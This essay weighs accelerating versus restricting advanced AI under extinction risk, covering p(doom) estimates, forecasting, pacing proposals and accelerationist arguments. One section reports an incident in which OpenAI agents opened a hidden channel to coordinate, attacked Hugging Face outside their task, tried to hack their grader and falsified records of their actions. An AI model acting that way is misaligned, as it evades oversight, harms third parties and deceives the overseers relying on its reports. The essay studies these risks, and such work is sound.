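# Accelerating or Restricting Advanced AI When It Could Cause Human Extinction

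## How fast to build, and how many may build

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, investors and researchers disagree about how quickly to build the most capable AI systems and who should be allowed to build them, given that such systems could kill everyone. The dispute reached legislators in Washington in 2026.

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including AI research itself. Superintelligence, in the sense that matters to arguments about extinction, is AI far more capable than people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the word for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. The US government now uses it much more loosely. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to rename AI in general "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump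 releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

### Why its builders expect it soon

Developers train a modern AI model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They start with a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a computer makes simple adjustments to them over and over until the model does well at its training tasks. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the result as grown more than designed. Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model. A frontier developer, a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its day, needs many thousands of specialised chips to supply that compute. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone with enough compute can run or alter it. The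 developer cannot take the copies back afterwards.

Compute is one reason builders think advanced AI may be near. Around 2017, OpenAI saw that more compute kept producing better results across several projects, and it reorganised its research accordingly. Pachocki regards most of the new algorithms since then as discoveries along the same path.

The other reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and so would leave human intelligence far behind. Whether the process has begun depends on how strictly the term is defined. *When AI builds itself*, published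 in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, requires a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. By that standard, the company was not there yet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says he thinks this is starting to happen across the industry.

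By December 2026 AI models operate computers, carry out research projects and work with one another. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, OpenAI researcher Pachocki notes that the models perform superhuman feats of software engineering, have made breakthroughs in frontier mathematics and are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems. AI models also speed up work on AI. In June 2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Salvaggio reports that in November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them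 suggests that progress has sped up much less than code output.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Of the successful tasks that took the company's agents (models that act through many steps on their own) between four and eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once.

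Builders have a commercial reason to make advanced AI sound close. Anthropic was about to sell shares, aiming at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, when METR's estimate came out. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they also asked the US government for ways to slow it down, a request that commercial motives don't obviously explain.

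An AI system whose aims differ from ours might gain so much control over computers, money and weapons that nobody could stop it, and then cause human extinction by killing people or taking what they need to live. People might also use AI to make a weapon that could cause extinction, such as an engineered pathogen.

In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was slight, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm, no better aligned with human aims, could have caused a catastrophe.

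### The two choices and the positions people take

Speed is how fast AI capabilities grow. A society can accelerate that growth, pace it by slowing it so that safety work can keep up, or pause the development of more capable AI for a time. Number is how many developers may build the most capable models, which could be anyone with the money and skill, a few developers, one, or none.

Broad acceleration means developing AI as fast as possible, with no cap on investment and no limit on who may take part. Restricted development limits who may build the most capable AI, how fast, or both. Concentration is a form of restricted development that leaves only one or a few developers.

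"Slower" can refer to several policies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes slowing progress in general, for example through less funding, shifting effort from riskier research to other work, and halting particular categories of AI until there is strong confidence in their safety. Someone may well want to halt one dangerous category but see no merit in cutting AI funding across the board.

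The main positions lie on a grid of speed and number:

| | Anyone may build | A few may build | One may build | Nobody may build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerate** | Effective accelerationism; defensive acceleration, for protective technology | An unrestrained race among leading companies | A national crash project | – |
| **Pace** | A general fall in AI funding | Pacing by agreement; mutual threats of sabotage | A single cautious international project | – |
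| **Pause** | – | – | – | A treaty halt |

Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that emerged online in 2022, want technology to advance as fast as possible and in as many hands as possible. They tend to see central control of AI as a greater danger than AI itself.

A national crash project would aim to build advanced AI quickly, but with only one builder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and thought the leading country would gain a decisive military advantage. He predicted that the US government would bring the leading work into one closely guarded project, and he wanted AI companies to start protecting their model weights and research secrets immediately. He also took loss of control seriously, and argued that a comfortable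 lead over China would give the project room to slow down at the most dangerous moment. Like the accelerationists, he wants to build quickly, but he rejects their openness.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, list what such a project must get right. It must stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its capabilities away from terrorists, and avoid building a system that escapes control. It must then turn a technical lead into a decisive one without letting the people in charge seize power.

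Pacing slows AI development while leaving several developers in the field. Amodei says companies could continue training and technical progress, but would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the length of US companies' lead over those in authoritarian states, chiefly China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. Several developers might also go slowly without any agreement if countries deterred one another by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, a scenario Barnett and Scher call the Threat of Sabotage. This works only while each side can see what the others are building and is able to damage it.

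Barnett and Scher themselves favour a halt. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it. No one would then develop or deploy frontier systems until the field had justified confidence that it could continue without catastrophe, which might take decades of research. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. Senator Bernie Sanders has pressed for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI in the United States, which would stop its development in that country only.

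Defensive acceleration fits the grid less well, because it concerns which technologies to speed up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in 2023. He wanted technologies that protect people, such as secure software and defences against pandemics, to be widely held and to advance ahead of those that help attackers. Barnett and Scher doubt that this can work, because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Pachocki gives the idea more weight, and considers the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, though he does not accept it as an excuse for recklessness.

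Speed and number should be considered separately because they can affect different dangers. Barnett and Scher grade each of their scenarios on four risks: loss of control, misuse, war, and the lasting entrenchment of a bad regime. In a world of private companies under light regulation, roughly the present one, they rate loss of control and misuse as high risks, and war and entrenchment as middling. Under a US national project, they rate misuse as low and the other three as high. By these grades, going from many developers to one while the race continues would lower the risk of misuse, raise the risks of war and entrenchment, and leave the risk of loss of control unchanged. The grades are the judgements of two researchers who prefer a halt, not measurements. But even an advocate of a national project who disputed every grade would have to address each danger separately.

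### How the dispute arose

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that delaying technology forgoes an enormous number of future lives, but that even a small cut in the risk of extinction justifies a very long delay. For most of the next two decades, people who feared AI worked on making it safe and, in Grace's experience, dismissed or ignored the option of slowing it. That changed in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but developers carried on, as the institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers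 of stronger ones. Accelerationists had begun publishing their principles in 2022, and the investor Marc Andreessen brought them to a wider audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Buterin's proposal followed a month later, and Aschenbrenner's essays the next year. In 2026 people inside the industry called for restraint. AI company employees issued their statement in July, and Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September. Berkowitz reports that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

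These people do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, yet he wants its capabilities to grow more slowly. In June 2026, his company supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

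The replies to the September essay also mix the two choices. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who objected that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, which is an objection about speed. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show their appeal to be a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that an industry shapes to its own advantage. If the worry is that such rules would shut out smaller competitors, it concerns how many may build. Evidence about Chinese progress is relevant to the first objection but hardly to the second, and someone who shares the fear of capture can still want every developer to slow down.

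This section begins with the size of the extinction risk, because a negligible risk would give little reason to restrict anyone. It then covers the case for investing without limit, followed by the benefits that restriction would delay, in lives and economic growth, weighed against the chance of human extinction. Even a high risk does not justify restriction unless restriction lowers it, so the section separately examines whether slower development and fewer developers would do that. It then covers whether development should be limited to one developer or a few, and whether the most capable models should have open weights. It ends with how to enforce a slowdown on every developer, and whether companies and states would hold back while a rival might not.

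## Estimating the risk of extinction

AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can calculate a rate from past cases. Estimates of extinction-level risk, the chance that AI kills all or nearly all people, are therefore judgements. People in the field call such an estimate their p(doom), and published figures range from nearly zero to 99.99%. The figures differ partly because people disagree and partly because people are answering different questions.

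### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Those asked about extinction saw one of three wordings, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The second wording limited the question to the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third counted only cases caused by a failure to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

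The third group's answer is odd because failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be likelier than extinction by AI overall. The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and fell steeply when it included sample odds of rare events. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey have more quantitative training, but they are experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and only 15% of those contacted took part.

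Respondents to the same survey disagreed about the best speed for AI progress. About 35% would have been most optimistic if progress were slower than it was at the time, and 38% if it were faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show a trend, and we cannot infer how likely someone thinks extinction is from their wish to slow down.

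In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, publishing the results in 2023. It recruited specialists and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events, and rewarded them for persuading one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The two groups still disagreed after months of debate.

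Superforecasters have a better forecasting record, but on different questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a commentary on the tournament, notes that they may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. It also finds little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events, and forecasting extinction by AI involves all three.

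### What the forecasting record shows

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that by July. AI researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

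Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at another set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the medians were mostly close. The median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%, but the median for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low.

The chance that AI causes extinction by a given date is the chance that AI capable of it exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI, once it exists, causes extinction. Todd's scoring bears mainly on the first factor, which limits how far it should shift the superforecasters' extinction estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to the first factor and 1% to the second, for a total of 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If she became certain that such AI would exist by then, her total would rise only to 1%. To reach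 10%, she would also have to think the AI ten times as likely to cause extinction, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. Faster progress could also raise the second factor if it left less time for safety work, but that would have to be argued separately.

Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output and employment by now. So far, they have been more accurate in doubting AI's effects outside the laboratory than in doubting its abilities. Superforecasters who gave a low extinction risk because they expected AI to develop slowly should now raise their estimates, but those who did so because they think people would contain a very capable AI have less reason to.

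### What insiders said in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In a post that drew more than 150 million views (Fortune, 2026), he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research into making AI systems' aims match human intentions (alignment), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he considers the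 risk from present models low and worries instead about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gives a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He doesn't claim that the number is precise, and says it reflects basic disputes that nobody will resolve in time. Unresolved disputes alone would not justify choosing 50% over 10%, but Irving also argues from what such systems could do, what would motivate them and how people would respond.

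Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. But in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, though he gave no number, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

Safety researchers at AI companies know unreleased models and their companies' safety plans better than outsiders do. They also chose to work on AI safety, often because they were already worried about AI. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many skilled AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The surveys cannot show whether studying the risk raises people's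 estimates or whether people who already fear it are more likely to study it.

### What the Hugging Face attack is evidence for

People in this debate can study a real incident, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

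In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found a channel for leaving each other messages. About 1,200 agents used it to share more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts.

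The attack is good evidence that capable agents can work together against their developer's restrictions without human direction, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies. But the attack is weak evidence about whether AI would try to kill people or hold on to power, because these agents were trying to get a passing score.

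How far the incident should move an estimate depends on how much more likely such an attack is if AI is going to cause extinction than if it is not. Someone who starts at 5% and thinks the attack is three times as likely in the first case should move to about 14%, because the odds go from 5:95 to 15:95. Someone who expected agents to cheat like this in either case should stay at 5%. One of the investigators was surprised by the attack and, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last.

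### Whether the numbers mean anything

Sceptics object that these probabilities are not based on anything measurable. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. Several people who take the danger seriously agree that the numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, says that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) that the risk was not zero and that anything more specific would be guessing. Researchers writing in Scientific American doubted that such forecasts help policymakers, and instead set out to test whether AI could pose an extinction threat at all.

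The objection is right about how people arrive at these numbers. An insurer can check its estimate of house fires against thousands of houses, but no one can check an estimate of human extinction against past cases. The wording of the question also affects the estimates people give, which shows that some aren't firmly committed to theirs.

The usual reply is that any policy implies some estimate of the risk. A government acts as though the risk is acceptable if it lets companies build without limit, and too high if it orders a halt, even if it never writes down a number. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability but still treats experts' estimates as useful for setting policy. How much risk people should accept is a separate question, but nobody can apply a limit on risk without some idea of how large the risk is.

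The reply shows that declining to estimate the risk is not neutral, but it does not show which estimate is right. It therefore makes sense to compare policies at several figures, say 0.4%, 5% and 50%. If the same policy is best at all three, the dispute over the number matters little. If the best policy changes between them, whoever recommends one should admit that the recommendation depends on a judgement that present evidence cannot settle.

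### What a figure must state

A usable estimate specifies an outcome, the date by which it would happen, and the policy it assumes. Most famous estimates leave out at least one of these. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's figure of 20%, which was for AI turning out "catastrophic", a broader category than extinction.

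| Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Hinton | Extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| Bengio, 2023 | Catastrophe | Not stated | 20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
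| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | Not stated | About 50% |

Deadlines easily change when estimates are repeated. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, but both Shendruk and The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030.

Estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare as yearly risks. If the risk is r in every year, humanity's chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is therefore about 1% a year, and the researchers' median of 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year. These yearly risks differ by a factor of twenty, although the original estimates differ only by a factor of two. If Hubinger's 10% applied to the period to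 the end of 2030 instead, his yearly risk would more than double.

The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful for AI. Hubinger thinks the danger is low now and will come with superintelligence, so his 1% is an average over low-risk years and very dangerous ones. Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the total. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2% has an average estimate of 1%, but her estimate of the risk over thirty years is about 23%, rather than the 26% that follows from a known risk of 1% a year.

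Policy is the factor that estimates most often omit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the researchers' question and specified that AI development continued unimpeded. The median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% in the original. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and AI had advanced for two years between the surveys, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from adding "unimpeded".

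When a risk estimate doesn't specify a policy, people often treat it as fixed, even though the policy under discussion would change it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will restrict AI, and puts the risk of extinction at 4% if they do and 16% if they don't. Her overall estimate is 10%. An opponent of restriction who assumes the risk is 10% either way will conclude that restriction only delays AI's benefits, but by her estimates it would cut the risk by 12 percentage points. A supporter who assumes restriction would remove the whole 10% is also mistaken, because a 4% risk would remain. An estimate may also be low because the forecaster expects governments to restrict AI, in which case it is a poor argument against restriction.

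Choosing a policy therefore takes at least two estimates, one for each option. Forecasters call these conditional forecasts. AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the problems still to solve. Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. If governments paused AI only after a frightening accident, years with a pause could look more dangerous than years without one, even if the pause made everyone safer. The forecaster has to compare what would happen with and without the pause from the same starting point.

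## Testing the case for investing without limit

Supporters of broad acceleration argue from physics, markets and the history of technology that people should build AI as fast as they can. They rarely give separate forecasts for worlds with and without restrictions. To justify having no limit at all, they must show either that the extinction risk is very low or that the gains outweigh it, and they can be right about AI's benefits without showing either.

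### The money and the policy behind it

The AI boom is backed by hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending, according to *AI加速与减速之争* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Investors hope for much larger returns. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic has been advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual economic output. A total addressable market is the revenue a company could earn if it won every customer it might serve.

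These investors reacted badly when Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026, although he insisted that controlling the pace did not mean cutting investment. 凤凰网 reports that on the following Monday, shares in the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 4% and shares in SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, fell 13%. An analyst at the investment bank Evercore warned that real cuts to research, hiring and capital spending at Anthropic and OpenAI would hurt financial markets.

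The US government has mostly sided with the investors. The Trump administration set out its policy in July 2025 in a plan included in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan directs agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI funding from states whose regulations might make that funding less effective. It also encourages open weights and a "try-first" culture in industries that have been slow to adopt AI. It sets no limit on model capabilities. Yet officials concede in the plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they order research into understanding and controlling AI systems.

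The Trump administration has disappointed some people who wanted faster development. In June 2026, Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* accused Trump of "shutting down AI", two years after the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed his campaign. But in September, Trump responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

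### Growth as a natural process

The best-known statement of effective accelerationism, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), starts from dissipative adaptation, the idea in physics that matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings and preserve its own form. According to the podcast Bankless, Beff Jezos is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI company Extropic.

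They argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy. In their view, life is such an arrangement, intelligence makes life better at capturing energy, and capitalism, which they consider a form of intelligence, captures it on the scale of a whole civilisation. They conclude that people should help this process along by speeding up the growth of intelligence and energy use, and that AI is the fastest way to do so.

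Someone could accept the physics and still reject the conclusion. Thermodynamics determines which changes can happen, but not how quickly they do or should happen. A tank of petrol releases the same energy whether it burns in an engine over a week or explodes in a second. It also doesn't follow that people should want whatever nature favours. In a comment below the essay, one reader imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

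The argument gives no reason to think extinction is unlikely. Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect intelligence to move into other materials in order to spread to the stars. They answer the worry that AI might replace us with unconscious "zombie" intelligence by predicting that conscious intelligence would outcompete it. But the process they want to accelerate would still have succeeded if conscious AI killed everyone and went on to capture more energy. Their argument makes human extinction seem less important, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks everyone's death would be a terrible loss.

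### The lives that slower AI would cost

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) bases his argument on concern for human lives. He says that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes and pandemics. Slowing AI would delay this, so he concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths a form of murder.

The word "any" is too strong. The government's AI Action Plan identified slow adoption, rather than a shortage of models, as the bottleneck, and named healthcare as an especially slow sector. If so, hospitals could save many people with existing models, even while developers held off on training more capable ones. Some cures may still depend on models not yet built, and a slowdown would delay those cures.

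Even if Andreessen's premises are true, they show only that delay would lead to deaths. Building faster would also put lives at risk if it raised the chance that AI kills everyone. To show that the gains from building faster outweigh this risk, he would need to estimate the losses from both delay and speed.

### What markets can discover

Andreessen also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of what people want is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that no central planner can collect it all. Markets can still use this knowledge, because prices reward sellers who serve buyers well, and other sellers must learn to do so or leave the market. Andreessen calls the market economy "a discovery machine" and concludes that free markets are the best way to organise a technological economy.

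Jezos and bayeslord reach a similar conclusion from biology. According to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They argue that heavy regulation makes firms more alike and so slows adaptation.

These arguments are convincing about how people will use AI. No ministry could have listed in advance everything that people would want from a chatbot. The arguments are less convincing about AI's faults, because neither markets nor natural selection can correct a fault that kills everyone the first time it appears. A market usually corrects a fault after it has hurt someone, when buyers leave, the seller fixes the product or goes out of business, and rivals learn from the failure. Natural selection also needs survivors, because it works by some members of a population leaving more descendants than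 others.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that Andreessen describes markets as an endless upward spiral without mentioning centuries of crashes. He could fairly reply that economies recovered from those crashes, but that reply doesn't apply to human extinction, which would be permanent. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was more like a market crash, because it did little damage and developers could learn from it. Relying on trial and error for advanced AI means trusting that humanity will survive every serious failure.

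Hayek's point about scattered knowledge also fits this risk poorly. Customers know whether a chatbot saves them time, but they know almost nothing about an unreleased model. The developer's staff know the most about it. Officials could limit the training of such models without guessing what customers want, but they would have to know which models are dangerous, and they would probably depend on the developers to tell them.

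### What past technologies can tell us

Andreessen complains that the myth of Prometheus keeps returning, in Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and Terminator, and says that markets and innovation have made people richer for centuries despite "continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". In the interview *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he said many common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. The implied argument is that people feared earlier technologies that made life better, so the fear of AI is probably mistaken too.

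Much of this history concerns jobs. Fortune (2026) reported in May on the case that Andreessen's firm, a16z, makes against an AI "job apocalypse". The article cited a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis that found that optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast AI will progress and whether new jobs will appear quickly enough. Past employment may help settle that dispute, but it is not evidence about extinction. Andreessen's examples of technology solving human problems include electric lighting and indoor heating, but these are not evidence about extinction either, because neither could have killed everyone.

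Humanity's survival of earlier technologies does not show that AI is safe, though people often infer that it does. If one of those technologies had caused extinction, nobody would be here to report it. Suppose that 1,000 planets each develop a technology with a 50% chance of killing everyone. About 500 survive, and historians on all of them can truthfully write that no technology has ever caused extinction. If the risk were only 0.1%, about 999 planets would survive, and their historians could write the same thing, as survivors could whatever the risk had been.

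Some philosophers treat survival as evidence of safety, because survival is more likely when the danger is low. In this example, that evidence would favour the safer technology by only two to one.

Near misses are better evidence, because people survive to report them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes one from the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. US warships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact and was carrying a nuclear torpedo. The captain and the political officer agreed to launch it, which would have been enough on any other submarine in the area. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Counting only disasters would make 1962 look like a safe year for nuclear weapons.

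### How accelerationists answered the calls for a slowdown

*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that, besides outside evaluation, Amodei proposed in his September essay that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to get authoritarian ones to join.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that President Trump acknowledged guardrails were possible but said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". This amounts to a claim that the risk is low, but he gave no argument for it in those remarks.

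David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, questioned people's motives, suggesting that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). If he is right, Coxon's warning deserves less weight as testimony, but the other evidence about AI's behaviour, including the attack on Hugging Face, would be unchanged.

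Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes some technology leaders as resenting the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

Sacks also argued that liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. He objected to suspending antitrust law for Anthropic and OpenAI "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability and market pressure would be enough only if a company stood to lose so much from a catastrophe that it would choose the right level of risk on its own.

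### Why rational investors take too much risk

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Andreessen argues for AI by pointing to a benefit of this kind. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. A company that receives so little of the benefit may well invest too little.

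Extinction would also be an externality, and a far larger one. A firm's owners can lose no more than the firm is worth, because limited liability protects their other property. If AI killed everyone, the firm's financial loss would be a tiny part of the total loss.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to build a more capable model. If all goes well, the firm gains $100 billion after costs. If that is 2% of the total gain, the share Nordhaus estimated innovators capture, everyone together gains $5 trillion. If the model kills everyone, the firm loses its $1 trillion. Humanity loses $8,000 trillion if we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million and leave out future generations.

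With a gain of G and a loss of L, the gamble breaks even when the chance of extinction is G/(G + L).

| | Gain if it goes well | Loss if everyone dies | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $0.1 trillion | $1 trillion | 9% |
| Everyone | $5 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 0.06% |

If the risk is 2%, the firm expects to profit from building the model, while humanity as a whole should expect a loss. This can happen even if everyone is sensible and well informed, because each firm weighs only its own gains and losses. Together, firms then invest more than would be good for everyone.

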